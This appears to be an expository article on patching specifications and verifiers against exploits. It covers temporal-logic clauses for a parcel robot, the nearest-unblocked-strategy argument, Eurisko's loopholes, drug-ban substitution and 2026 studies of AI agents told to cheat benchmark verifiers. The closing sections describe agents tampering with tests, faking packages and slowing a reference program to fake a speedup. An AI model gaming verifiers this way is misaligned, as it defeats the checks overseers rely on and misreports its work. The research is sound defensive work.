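Here p U q, "p until q", means that q happens at some step and p holds at every step before that. The clause looks right, but the toss satisfies it. The condition F s limits the clause to runs in which the gripper does get to the shelf, and in the toss it never does. Dwyer and colleagues point this out as a general feature of scopes: if the events that mark out a scope don't occur, the property counts as true. The authors need the scope called "after h until s", which has the formula

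G((h ∧ ¬s) → (¬r W s)).

The operator W is a weaker "until" that doesn't require the second event to happen. The toss breaks this clause because the gripper is holding the parcel at step 2 and lets go at step 4 without having reached the shelf.

The two scopes are worded almost identically in English, so an author can easily pick the wrong one. Dwyer and colleagues believed that patterns would make specifications more likely to be correct, but had only anecdotal evidence. Software that fills in the templates can also generate incorrect properties, and fortiss' 2019 bug report *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* documents this for two of them.

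A language model can also write the clause, as the fixer does in the loop that Zhong and colleagues built. The model has to work out what the authors want from very little evidence, and it may settle on the first plausible reading. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent*, look at this problem in program repair, where the patch changes a program and not its specification. One of their examples is a program that should count the uppercase vowels at even positions in a string, with positions numbered from zero. The only evidence of the bug is a test in which the string "aBCdEf" should give 1 and the program returns 0. A language model proposes three purposes for the program:

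- count all uppercase vowels,
- count uppercase vowels at even positions,
- count vowels of either case at even positions.

The test rules out the third reading, under which "aBCdEf" would give 2. The other two readings give 1, so a repair based on the first reading would pass the test even though it is wrong.

Ye and colleagues' system tells the model that its first reading was wrong, asks for another, and then has it write tests on which the readings disagree. For example, the string "AeioOU" gives 3 if all uppercase vowels count and 2 if only those at even indices do. The same method should work for clauses. A model could propose several clauses and find a run on which they differ, such as the regrip. The specification's authors would then only have to say whether they accept that run, which is easier than comparing formulas.

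### Learning the formula from runs

If good runs are available as well as bad ones, an algorithm can write the clause. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, find the smallest formula that every good run satisfies and every bad run violates. They measure size by counting distinct subformulas, so G(r → s) has size 4: r, s, r → s and the whole formula. For each size n, starting from 1, their program generates a set of logical constraints that can be satisfied if and only if some formula of size n fits all the runs. A general-purpose solver tries each set in turn, and the first solution gives the formula. Neider and Gavran work with infinite runs, but the method also works for finite ones, for which *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) poses the same problem.

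The formula must be small because otherwise the problem is trivial. For any good run and any bad run, a program can find the first step at which they differ and write that difference down as a formula. The toss and the carry first differ at step 4, when the gripper opens in one and stays closed in the other, so XXX¬r ("no release at step 4") separates them. Neider and Gavran reject such formulas because they overfit, describing the particular examples rather than what the examples have in common. XXX¬r is almost as narrow as a clause that forbids only the toss.

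A small clause isn't necessarily a sensible one either. The toss and the carry begin in the same way, so no single proposition separates them. The smallest formula that does is F s, "the gripper is at the shelf at some step". The table lists four formulas that accept the carry and reject the toss, and shows which of three other runs each one accepts.

| Formula | Size | Toss the parcel, then move the empty gripper to the shelf | Hold the parcel one step longer, then toss it | Set it down halfway, regrip and carry on |
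| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F s | 2 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| G(r → s) | 4 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| F(h ∧ s) | 4 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| XXX¬r | 5 | rejects | accepts | accepts |

No two of the formulas agree on all three runs. Given only the two stored runs, the only reason to prefer one formula to another is size, and F s is the smallest. If F s became the new clause, the robot could keep tossing parcels as long as it waved its gripper at the shelf afterwards.

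With the toss as the only example, the result is even worse, because the smallest formula that fits a single bad run is "false", which rejects every run. Neider and Roy (2025), in their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, note the opposite case, where all the examples are good runs and the smallest formula that fits them is "true", which every run satisfies. So learning a clause from the toss requires stored good runs, and learning a useful one requires a varied set of them.

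More examples help. Neider and Gavran generated 192 sets of random runs from common patterns, with 50 to 5,000 runs in each set. One version of their method learned formulas from small subsets of these runs, and it often recovered the formula that had generated them. But those runs were random, and some satisfied a known formula while others violated it. In patching, each round adds one more bad run, found by an optimizer searching for the best-scoring run the current clauses allow.

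The alternative is to restrict the form of the learned formula. In *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the good run it goes from A to B and stays there. In the bad run it goes from B into R and never leaves. A learner might return "start in A, then stay in B", which fits both runs, but the developer only wants the robot not to get stuck in R. The paper's tool, ATLAS, lets the user require, for instance, that the formula mention R or begin with G ("always").

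ATLAS can also look for the formula closest to an existing one, which is what a patch usually needs. In another example, a robot arm has the specification F(green) ∧ G(¬red), which means it must reach the green region and never touch the red one. The designer decides that the arm should also visit the blue region and marks some runs as good or bad on that basis. ATLAS keeps both old clauses and adds F(blue). On 20 repair problems of this kind, it found the expected formula every time within a three-minute limit. Neider and Gavran's tool, which can't take the old specification into account, found it in one. The researchers had generated the good runs from the formula they expected, so the test shows that staying close to the old specification helps when the right answer is a small edit away, but not how often that is the case.

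A learner that starts from scratch may have to discard its formula whenever a new exploit arrives. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) gives an example in which two more bad runs make the earlier formula wrong. Adding a clause for each exploit avoids this, and the extra length is bounded if each clause is the smallest formula that rejects its exploit and keeps the good runs. The smallest single formula that rejects all n exploits and keeps the good runs also rejects each exploit, so no clause is longer than that formula. The n clauses together are therefore at most about n times as long as it.

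### Testing the clause before adopting it

Whoever writes the clause, the authors should test it as they tested G(r → s), but on every legitimate run they have stored, not just the carry. The solver in Zhong and colleagues' loop does a similar check with new honest attempts. If a patch edits old clauses, the authors also have to recheck every stored exploit, because an edit, unlike an added clause, can allow an old exploit again.

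Feng and colleagues turn this into a precise rule. Their system holds a set of checks, version v, and a growing store of labelled cases. An attacking model adds three kinds of case: work that should pass, work with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other language models label the cases without seeing the checks. Let C<sub>v</sub> be the stored cases on which version v agrees with the label, and N<sub>v</sub> the newly added cases on which it disagrees. (Feng and colleagues call these G and F, letters that stand for "always" and "eventually" here.) A proposed repair agrees with the labels on some set C′ of the stored cases and can't reach a verdict on some set U′. The system accepts the repair only if

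C<sub>v</sub> ⊆ C′, N<sub>v</sub> ∩ C′ ≠ ∅ and U′ = ∅.

The repair still handles correctly every case the old version got right, fixes at least one new failure, and decides every stored case. Suppose the store holds the carry, labelled acceptable, and the toss, labelled an exploit. F d alone gets the carry right and the toss wrong.

| Clause added to F d | Cases it gets right | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
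| G ¬r, "never release" | toss | refused, because it loses the carry |
| the "between" pattern | carry | refused, because it fixes nothing |
| G(r → s) | carry, toss | accepted |
| F s | carry, toss | accepted |

Under this rule, the set of correctly judged cases can never shrink. If the system accepts a repair, the new version gets everything in C′ right, and C′ contains C<sub>v</sub>. If it rejects the repair, it keeps the old version, which gets C<sub>v</sub> right. The system never deletes a case, and it records each judgement once per version and reuses it, so a check that relies on a language model can't give a different result later. Each accepted repair also adds at least one case to the set. If the final store holds |Q| cases and the first version got |C<sub>0</sub>| of them right, there can be at most |Q| − |C<sub>0</sub>| accepted repairs.

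The share of correct cases can still fall. If the checks get 8 of 10 cases right and the attacker adds five that they get wrong, a repair that fixes one of the five leaves the score at 9 of 15, or 60%, down from 80%. The third condition can also halt repairs, because one stored case that no version can decide blocks every later repair until someone resolves it.

Feng and colleagues state two larger limits. They didn't measure the accuracy of the language models that supply the labels, and the rule protects a wrong label as firmly as a right one. If a labeller wrongly marks the regrip as an exploit, G(r → s) agrees with the label. The system will then refuse any repair that allows regripping, because the repair would contradict a label that the checks already match.

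The rule is also limited to the cases in the store. F s passes because nobody has stored the run in which the robot tosses the parcel and then moves its gripper to the shelf. To reduce this risk, the system also requires fresh near-miss cases around each repair. An attacker ought to produce cases like that run, but nothing guarantees that it will. Feng and colleagues also compared their finished checks with the graders of two benchmarks. On 82.3% of pairs of attempts in one benchmark and 80.5% in the other, the checks didn't reverse the grader's order. However, the system may have seen some of those attempts while building the checks, so these figures don't measure how well the checks judge new attempts.

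## Why might the optimizer move to a similar exploit after each patch?

Once the authors add P1, the shortest run that satisfies F d ∧ G(r → s) is the drop. The gripper carries the parcel to the shelf but opens while still high, so the parcel falls. The drop takes seven steps, one more than the toss. The authors object to it for nearly the same reason, since the gripper again lets go too early.

AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital entry on the nearest unblocked strategy that designers should expect results like this when they remove bad behaviour one piece at a time.

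### The happiness example

In the entry's example, an AI has the goal of human happiness, defined as a function of people's brain states. At first it tells jokes, organizes files and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers then give it more computing power, which widens the range of plans it can consider, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units for any event in which the AI administers heroin. A slightly smarter version plans to use cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the current schedule of prohibited drugs, it considers inventing one that isn't listed.

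The programmers then penalize the forcible administration of any psychoactive drug by the AI. The AI's next plans are to build a separate machine that administers heroin, to pay humans to do it, and to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. The programmers penalize persuasion, the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. But it keeps getting smarter until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then finds that it could alter human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

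The entry puts this into symbols. U<sub>i</sub> is the AI's scoring function in round i, X<sub>i</sub> is the best behaviour available under it, and P<sub>i</sub> is the penalty that the programmers devise when they see X<sub>i</sub>. The next scoring function is

U<sub>i+1</sub> = U<sub>i</sub> + P<sub>i</sub>,

where P<sub>i</sub> is negative for the behaviour they want to exclude. The AI then settles on a new best behaviour that looks acceptable. Later its range of options grows, and the best behaviour under U<sub>i+1</sub> becomes X<sub>i+1</sub>, which differs from X<sub>i</sub> by about as little as it takes to avoid the penalty.

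Unlike this AI, the parcel robot has all five of its behaviours available from the start, so its next search after a patch finds the next exploit. In the happiness example, a patch appears to work for a while because the AI can't yet think of the plan that gets round it, and programmers could easily conclude that they had fixed the problem. Yudkowsky grants that the story might end safely if the AI went on checking new kinds of plan with its users indefinitely, hid nothing and let them edit it, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

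### When the argument applies

The entry gives three conditions under which designers should expect the problem to recur.

- *The AI searches by consequences.* It chooses actions for what they lead to, so if it can't use one route to a goal, a similar route may also lead there. Any other search will do as well, provided that a similar behaviour can meet the criterion that favoured the original.
- *The domain is rich.* There are too many relevant behaviours near the forbidden one for designers to be sure that they have described them all.
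- *Nobody has stated exactly what is valuable.* The scoring function only approximates what the designers want.

Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. If a program is averse to playing in the centre square, a person can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is strategically almost equivalent to it. An AI barred from using heroin could turn to many other chemicals and methods that would serve its purpose about as well.

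Chess is too rich for people to reliably identify winning moves, but a program can recognise a won position exactly, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches to define winning. Yudkowsky qualifies this with a hypothetical early chess program that plays badly and, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its designers forbid that move, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. The program's goal is exact, but the rule it uses to pick moves approximates that goal poorly, and the ban doesn't change that rule. An exact definition of success is therefore enough only if the search really uses it.

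The parcel robot minimizes steps, so it chooses behaviours by their consequences, and F d captures the intent only roughly. The robot's domain of five behaviours isn't rich, but a real arm's is.

Telling the AI to do the task in any way except a weird, worthless one would prevent these exploits if the AI already had the full human concept of low value. Yudkowsky argues that "worthless" is a short word for something complicated. He compares it with "poisonous", a single word for a set of molecules whose boundary would take a very long chemical description. A handful of forbidden examples won't teach the AI the concept, because they can't cover all the ways a plan can be bad.

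His term for such a difficulty is *patch-resistant*. The LessWrong entry on the term applies it to problems that simple fixes only recreate somewhere else. People who call the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem patch-resistant believe that an AI could in principle have a goal covering everything its designers care about, and that such a goal would remove most of the problem, but that nobody yet knows how to build one. They may still believe that the problem is solvable.

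### Is the next best behaviour also the nearest?

The Arbital entry describes the AI's next choice both as the next-best option and as the option most similar to the forbidden one. An optimizer looks for the next-best option, which is also the most similar one only if no less similar option scores higher.

Let U(x) be the score of behaviour x, and let D(x, y) be some measure of how different two behaviours are. Suppose that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance:

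|U(x) − U(y)| ≤ L · D(x, y).

The optimizer has found x\*, the behaviour with the highest score, and the authors add a clause that forbids it. Suppose the clause still allows some behaviour x′ at a distance of at most ε from x\*. Then x′ scores at least U(x\*) − Lε. The new optimum, y\*, is the best of everything that the clause allows, including x′, so it scores at least as much as x′. It can't score more than x\*, because adding a clause doesn't create new options. Together these give

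U(x\*) − Lε ≤ U(x′) ≤ U(y\*) ≤ U(x\*).

So if the clause leaves something close to the old exploit, the next optimum will be almost as good by the optimizer's standard. If an acceptable behaviour is much worse by that standard, the optimizer won't choose it. Write g for the best behaviour that the authors would accept. Whenever

Lε < U(x\*) − U(g),

the next optimum has to be another exploit.

In the parcel example, the score is minus the number of steps. Suppose the robot takes six steps when it tosses the parcel from three metres away and ten when it carries it. Suppose also that moving the release point by one metre changes the length of the run by at most two steps, counting fractions of a step, so L is 2. If a patch forbids only releases from more than 2.9 metres, a toss from 2.9 metres is still allowed, and ε is 0.1. The next optimum then takes at most 6.2 steps, so it can't be the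 ten-step carry. The same reasoning holds for any patch that still allows a toss less than two metres from the old release point.

A broader clause weakens the argument. If the clause forbids every release from more than half a metre away, ε rises to 2.5 and the guarantee is only that some run takes 11 steps or fewer. The carry already meets that bound, so the inequality no longer implies a further exploit, though one may still exist. P1 is broader still, since it forbids every release away from the shelf, and the drop appeared anyway because it takes much less time than the worst case allows.

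The inequality also limits only the new optimum's score, so a behaviour quite unlike x\* may score higher than x′. To conclude that the new optimum lies within some distance R of the old one, we would need to know that every allowed behaviour farther away than R scores less than U(x\*) − Lε. There is no general reason why the old exploit and its neighbours should score so much higher than every other allowed behaviour.

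The result also depends on how D measures distance. If D is the difference in score, the next-best behaviour is the nearest one by definition, so the argument is trivially true. With a more intuitive measure of distance, L can be very large. For example, a verifier that awards 1 or 0 may pass one program and fail another that differs by a single character, so programs that are close together may not have similar scores.

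Another reason to expect similar exploits is that many searches start from the last exploit and try small changes to it. Such a search will tend to find something similar, even if a very different behaviour would be better. This applies to some degree to the "hacker" model in Zhong and colleagues' loop, because its input includes its earlier failed attempts.

#### The parcel robot's second patch

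The authors object to the drop because the gripper opens too high, so they write

P2 = G(r → l)

or "always, if the gripper releases the parcel, the gripper is low". In the drop, r is true and l is false at the moment of release, so P2 rejects it. In the carry, the gripper lowers the parcel onto the shelf before it opens, so r and l are true together. The authors adopt the clause, and the specification becomes

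F d ∧ G(r → s) ∧ G(r → l).

The search now returns the push, which takes eight steps. In this run the robot never grips the parcel, so it never releases it. The proposition r is therefore false at every step, and both clauses hold vacuously. Any further clause of the form G(r → …) would also hold, so adding more conditions on how the gripper lets go can't rule out the push.

The move from the toss to the drop fits the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy, because in both behaviours the robot grips the parcel, lifts it and lets go too soon. The move from the drop to the push fits much less well. Of the three remaining behaviours, the carry is arguably most like the drop, since it follows the same route but lowers the parcel before letting go. If the optimizer had chosen the nearest allowed behaviour, it would have chosen the carry and patching would have ended. It chose the push because the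 push takes eight steps and the carry takes ten.

#### Patching a finite list

With finitely many behaviours, patching has to end even if each patch forbids only the behaviour that the search has just returned. The optimizer returns behaviours in descending order of score until it reaches one that the authors accept.

This guarantee helps little if the list is long. Six propositions, each true or false, allow 64 combinations at each step, so a ten-step run has 64<sup>10</sup> possible descriptions, more than a billion billion. Many of them are physically impossible, but a team that removed the rest one at a time would still never finish. In the happiness example, the list also grows between rounds.

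### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with the Arbital entry's basic view in a comment on it, but drew a different lesson. He reads the argument as a reason to give up on building an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. He thinks nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes something and rules out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because that looks "totally doomed". He doesn't find other ad hoc stand-ins for human values promising either. If designers want something they can't define, he argues, they have to build a system that doesn't maximize anything explicitly defined.

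This explains why Christiano tends to say he doesn't expect such a difficulty to be a problem, while Yudkowsky calls it serious. Christiano means that a design with this difficulty will probably be unworkable for many other reasons too, so reasonable people will be working on something else. He also suggests that AI researchers who dismiss the difficulty may not expect advanced systems to have explicitly represented goals.

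Yudkowsky answered that he had trouble finding a proposition on which he and Christiano sharply disagreed. His best guess was whether advanced agents will take the maximum of anything over a rich space of options. He thought they would, and he expected Christiano to say no because *approval agents*, which do what an overseer would approve of, don't work like that. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that approval agents would turn out to maximize something once somebody spelled out the design in more detail. He promised to edit the entry to tie the problem to maximizing over a rich domain in which nobody can write down values precisely.

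The inequality above supports Yudkowsky on one point, because it holds even if nobody wrote the score by hand. If an agent picks whichever action has the highest predicted approval, U is the prediction. If the prediction is too high for one action, it may be almost as high for similar ones, and correcting it for that action will leave the others uncorrected. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't pick the maximum, so the disagreement is about whether useful agents can do without maximizing.

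Christiano was discussing designs for safe advanced AI when he said he expected nobody to build systems of this kind, and his expectation can hold only for such designs. People who write rewards and verifiers for today's AI systems do use an explicit score, and many amend it when they find an exploit.

### Eurisko and the tournament rules

An early example of an optimizer working against changing rules is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University and that learned rules of thumb by trying things out. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes using it to design fleets for the national tournaments of a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has about 50 design parameters with about ten possible values each, which gives roughly 10<sup>50</sup>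 possible ships, and a fleet can contain up to 100 different designs. This is a rich domain in Yudkowsky's sense.

The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships, and most players brought something similar. Eurisko started from such a fleet too. It altered the design, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time and removed the rules he thought were wrong. He gives himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and says neither could have won alone.

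Eurisko's fleet for 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. It won the tournament. Lenat says that Eurisko found loopholes in the game, not insights into naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet also included one tiny ship so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the line alone while all the others withdrew for repairs.

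The organizers then changed the rules. They banned repairs, which made the tiny ship almost useless. A companion paper by Lenat describes two other tricks that they dealt with:

- Fighters normally needed a carrier to bring them to the battle. Eurisko's fighters had just enough equipment to get there alone, and then threw it away. The new rules made this design illegal.
- Every fleet had to keep some of its tonnage in the rear as fuel tenders, ships that supply the others with fuel. Lenat's team, following one of Eurisko's rules of thumb, used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could change places with fresh ones. The new rules made the exchange slower.

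Lenat said the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Eurisko's new fleet won again in 1982. Lenat then expected another set of rules for 1983, including a ban on fuel tanks that ships could drop in flight. According to a LessWrong article on Eurisko, the organizers told him after the second win that they would cancel the competition if he entered again.

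Some of this looks like a nearest unblocked strategy. A ship that sinks itself serves much the same purpose as one that swaps places with a tender, since both get a damaged ship out of the way, although Lenat doesn't say that one trick replaced the other. But the fleet as a whole went from mostly slow, heavily armoured ships in 1981 to mostly very fast ships with no armour in 1982. Eurisko had kept its general rules of thumb, in particular one that favoured nearly extreme designs, and these led it to a very different fleet once the game's rules changed.

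However, the case is weak evidence about added clauses, because the organizers did more than add prohibitions. For example, they made large weapons much cheaper, and a price change alters the ranking of designs that were already legal. The new loopholes could have come from changes like this, which an added clause can't make. The case also involved only one program in two tournaments, and a human did more than half of the work by his own estimate.

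### Bans on new drugs

The Arbital entry also claims that when a law forbids a profitable activity, people very often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the letter of the law. The entry gives no measurements, but some exist for the trade in new synthetic drugs. When a law bans compounds by name, a manufacturer who wants to stay legal can look for a similar compound that isn't on the list.

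Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, counted the drugs that laboratories detected in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2007 and 2022. They compared the counts with the dates of drug laws in Britain and in China, where much of the supply originates. The clearest pattern concerns *synthetic cannabinoids*, laboratory-made drugs that act on the same receptors as the main active substance in cannabis. China banned a first group of them by name in 2015 and a second group in 2018. In 2021 it banned a whole class, defined by chemical structure. Adding up the researchers' counts according to the year in which China controlled each compound gives this table of detections:

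| Compounds | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled in 2015 | 15 | 9 | 18 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Controlled in 2018 | 0 | 8 | 41 | 54 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Controlled in 2021 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 81 | 100 | 10 |
| Outside these bans, or unidentified | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 69 | 87 | 63 | 89 | 112 | 14 |

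In the year after China's 2018 bans, detections of the newly banned compounds fell from 54 to 5, while detections of compounds that China had not yet banned rose from 5 to 50. By 2021, total detections were higher than before the 2018 bans. The replacements were close relatives of the banned compounds, as their names suggest. The main compound banned in 2018 was 5F-MDMB-PINACA, and the replacements included 5F-MDMB-PICA and 4F-MDMB-BINACA. The 2015 bans fit this pattern less well, because one of the compounds banned that year, AB-FUBINACA, became more common for three years afterwards.

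The class ban had a much larger effect, as we would expect from the inequality for a broad clause, and detections fell from 112 to 14. Chemists still found compounds outside the definition, including two in the 2022 data. One lacks a part of the molecule that the definition requires, and the other has its parts joined in a different way. *Identification of AD‐18, 5F‐MDA‐19, and pentyl MDA‐19 in seized materials* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2022) reports three kinds of cannabinoid outside the definition in powders seized soon after the ban. *Do-it-yourself synthetic cannabinoid receptor agonist precursors* describes online sellers of unfinished compounds that the ban doesn't cover, for buyers to turn into the finished drug.

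In the case of opioids, the replacement differed from the original in structure but was similar in effect. According to TalkingDrugs' *Playing whack-a-mole*, China banned six variants of fentanyl in 2015, another 25 over the next four years, and then the whole class in 2019. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* links class-wide bans in China and the United States to the appearance of other opioids, of which the nitazenes are now the most common. *Nitazenes*, a review of these drugs, describes them as structurally distinct from fentanyl. But they act on the same receptors and produce similar effects, and buyers pay for the effects.

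The choice of distance matters here because a seller's profit depends mainly on what the drug does, while the law defines the class by the drug's structure. The ban on fentanyl variants covered a broad range of structures, but it didn't cover other drugs with similar effects. At first China banned nitazenes by name too: two in 2013, one in 2021 and four in 2024, according to TalkingDrugs. In 2025 it banned them as a class because, according to an official quoted in China Services Info's *China clamps down on nitazene-related substances*, people were abusing new substitutes despite the existing controls.

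Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the British, Chinese and United Nations measures came too close together, and they say their data can't establish cause. Coroners report deaths voluntarily, and laboratories find only the drugs they screen for. A new compound outside the class could therefore have gone unnoticed in 2022, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

A drug law is also closer to a penalty than to a hard clause, because people can break it. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 defines drugs by their effect and forbids the import and sale of nearly anything psychoactive unless the law exempts it, which leaves almost no similar drug legal. Detections of synthetic cannabinoids still rose from 19 in 2016 to 87 in 2018. Sellers were breaking the Act rather than using a loophole in it, and the manufacturers were mostly abroad.

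The next best drug after a ban may also be an old one. Rock and colleagues suggest that some users of new stimulants went back to cocaine after the Act, and detections of cocaine rose from 597 in 2016 to 1,779 in 2022. The Act can't fully explain that rise, because detections had already doubled between 2011 and 2015, from 236 to 502. But if the Act did send some buyers to cocaine, they moved to a product that was already illegal, which can't happen under hard clauses.

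Laws that ban whole classes of drugs seem to slow the search for new compounds without ending it. *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* reports that the number of new drugs in Europe had been falling, and that researchers mainly credit changes in the law. Some countries, including Germany from 2016, had begun to ban groups of drugs that share a chemical structure. Europe still recorded 46 new substances in 2020, and 50 in 2025 according to the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA, 2026).

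## What happened when the loop was run against AI agents?

Three studies from 2026 ran patching loops in which language models searched for the exploits and wrote the patches. Two patched verifiers, which are test programs. The third patched rubrics, which list what an answer should and shouldn't contain and assign points to each item. None patched a temporal-logic formula.

Much of the parcel example still applies. A submission normally has to pass every test in a verifier, so a new test acts like a hard clause. A rubric adds up points, so a new criterion acts more like a penalty.

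The parcel robot can't change the meaning of G(r → s), but an AI agent often works on the same computer that later runs the verifier, so it can tamper with the tests or with programs they rely on. Some of the patches therefore change where the verifier runs or which files it reads, without changing its requirements. The search is also less exact than the parcel robot's, because a language model instructed to cheat returns whatever exploit it happens to find.

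### How many verifiers had a gap

Before patching anything, Zhong and colleagues checked how often agents could beat existing verifiers. They asked three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to find shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. The models couldn't see the verifiers. They earned the reward in 4,848 attempts, and a language-model judge classified about 75% of these as exploits. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false positives. By their count, 323 tasks (16%) had at least one exploit.

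*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same audit, with the same three models, 4,848 rewarded attempts and 3,632 exploits among them. But it counts 409 affected tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. Both papers find 238 affected tasks in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, so the difference comes entirely from the benchmarks related to Terminal Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks. For Terminal Bench 2.0, one paper counts 13 affected tasks out of 89 and the other counts 47. The two teams may have handled duplicate tasks differently. Until somebody reconciles the counts, neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how common exploitable verifiers are.

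Many of these tasks had several unrelated exploits. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by using fake software packages, a fake process, or a fake version of the program that reports the resolutions. Patching one exploit leaves the other two, which is the usual argument for searching again after every patch. According to Zhong and colleagues, the Terminal Bench team had run an exploit-seeking agent once during its own audit and reviewed the results by hand. Zeng and colleagues say the official Terminal Bench repository has since adopted an earlier version of their loop to audit its tasks.

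### Attackers that can't see the verifier

Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both the "hacker" and the "fixer" in their loop, then tested the finished verifiers with stronger models to see whether a weak model's patches would hold against a strong one. They gave the weak hacker one advantage, access to the verifier's source code. They also let fixers working on different tasks share their patches.

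They measured the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts in which an agent instructed to cheat gets the reward without doing the task. They also measured the *legitimate pass rate*, which is the share of ordinary attempts that the verifier accepts. Some attackers also got a description of an exploit that other people had already published.

The first test used KernelBench, in which agents write fast code for graphics processors. Its 100 basic tasks share one verifier, so the researchers tested it on a single task, multiplying two matrices. They collected 15 published kinds of exploit and had Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt each one about nine times. Before any patching, 62% of these attacks succeeded, as did 76% of attacks made without a description of an exploit. From round 8 onwards, no attack of either kind succeeded. The success rates for Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in the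 loop, also fell to zero, from 44% with a description and 61% without one.

The attackers in these figures couldn't adapt, because the researchers generated the attacks once and ran the same submissions against every version of the verifier. That is reasonable for an attacker that sees neither the verifier nor its verdicts, since it would have submitted the same code anyway. But the stronger models never got to search again after a patch, which is the behavior the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument is about.

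Reading the source code helped the weak hacker find exploits that stronger models missed. On one task, it slowed down the reference program that its code was timed against, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro never found this exploit in 49 uninformed attempts at the task. Sharing patches between tasks also helped. The final verifier for the matrix task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

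When the researchers removed both the source code and the sharing, the loop stopped after two rounds and labeled the verifier robust. Opus 4.7 then beat this verifier exactly as often as the unpatched one, in 44% of attempts with a description and 61% without. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 52% of attempts with a description and 20% without.

Terminal Bench was harder to patch because each task has its own tests. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 77 of its tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at exploiting them fell from 39% to 17% when it was given no description of an exploit, but only from 50% to 39% when it was given one. People had found all eight of the described exploits, most of which tamper with programs that the verifier relies on. All eight became less successful, but the most successful still worked in 73% of attempts, down from 87%. The loop was much better at blocking exploits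 that a language model comes up with by itself than those that people had found.

### Attackers that can read the verifier

Zeng and colleagues first changed where the verifiers ran, rather than adding a clause. They moved each verifier into a fresh container, a sealed-off computing environment that the agent can't reach, and copied in only the files on a list of what the agent was supposed to produce. This *separation* rules out direct tampering, though a tampered file can still be copied in if the list is careless. The fixer could then patch the tests, the agent's environment or the list.

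The loop ran for up to 15 rounds. A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the searching and patching for Terminal Bench, and three stronger models tested the result. Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers that can read the current verifier and the list of files. The earlier study had used such attackers only inside the loop. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as percentages of attempts. An uninformed attacker gets only the task and the instruction to cheat.

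| State of the verifier | Legitimate pass rate | Uninformed attacks | Attacks with published exploits | Informed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Round 0 (separated only) | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Round 2 | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| Round 5 | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| Round 10 | 91.5 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 |
| Round 15 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

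Separating the verifier did more on its own against published exploits than 15 rounds of patching did without separation. When Zeng and colleagues ran the whole loop without separating the verifier, 82.0% of those exploits still worked at the end. Most of the exploits depend on tampering. A patch that forbids one way of tampering leaves the others open, while separation removes the access that most of them need.

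Separation barely affected attackers that could read the verifier. They still succeeded in 96.1% of attempts, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, another tester, rose from 82.4% to 89.9%. Only the patches lowered these rates. For Opus 5, the patches cut the rate by about 19 percentage points in the first two rounds and about 14 more in the next 13. After round 15, at least one of three informed attempts still succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks.

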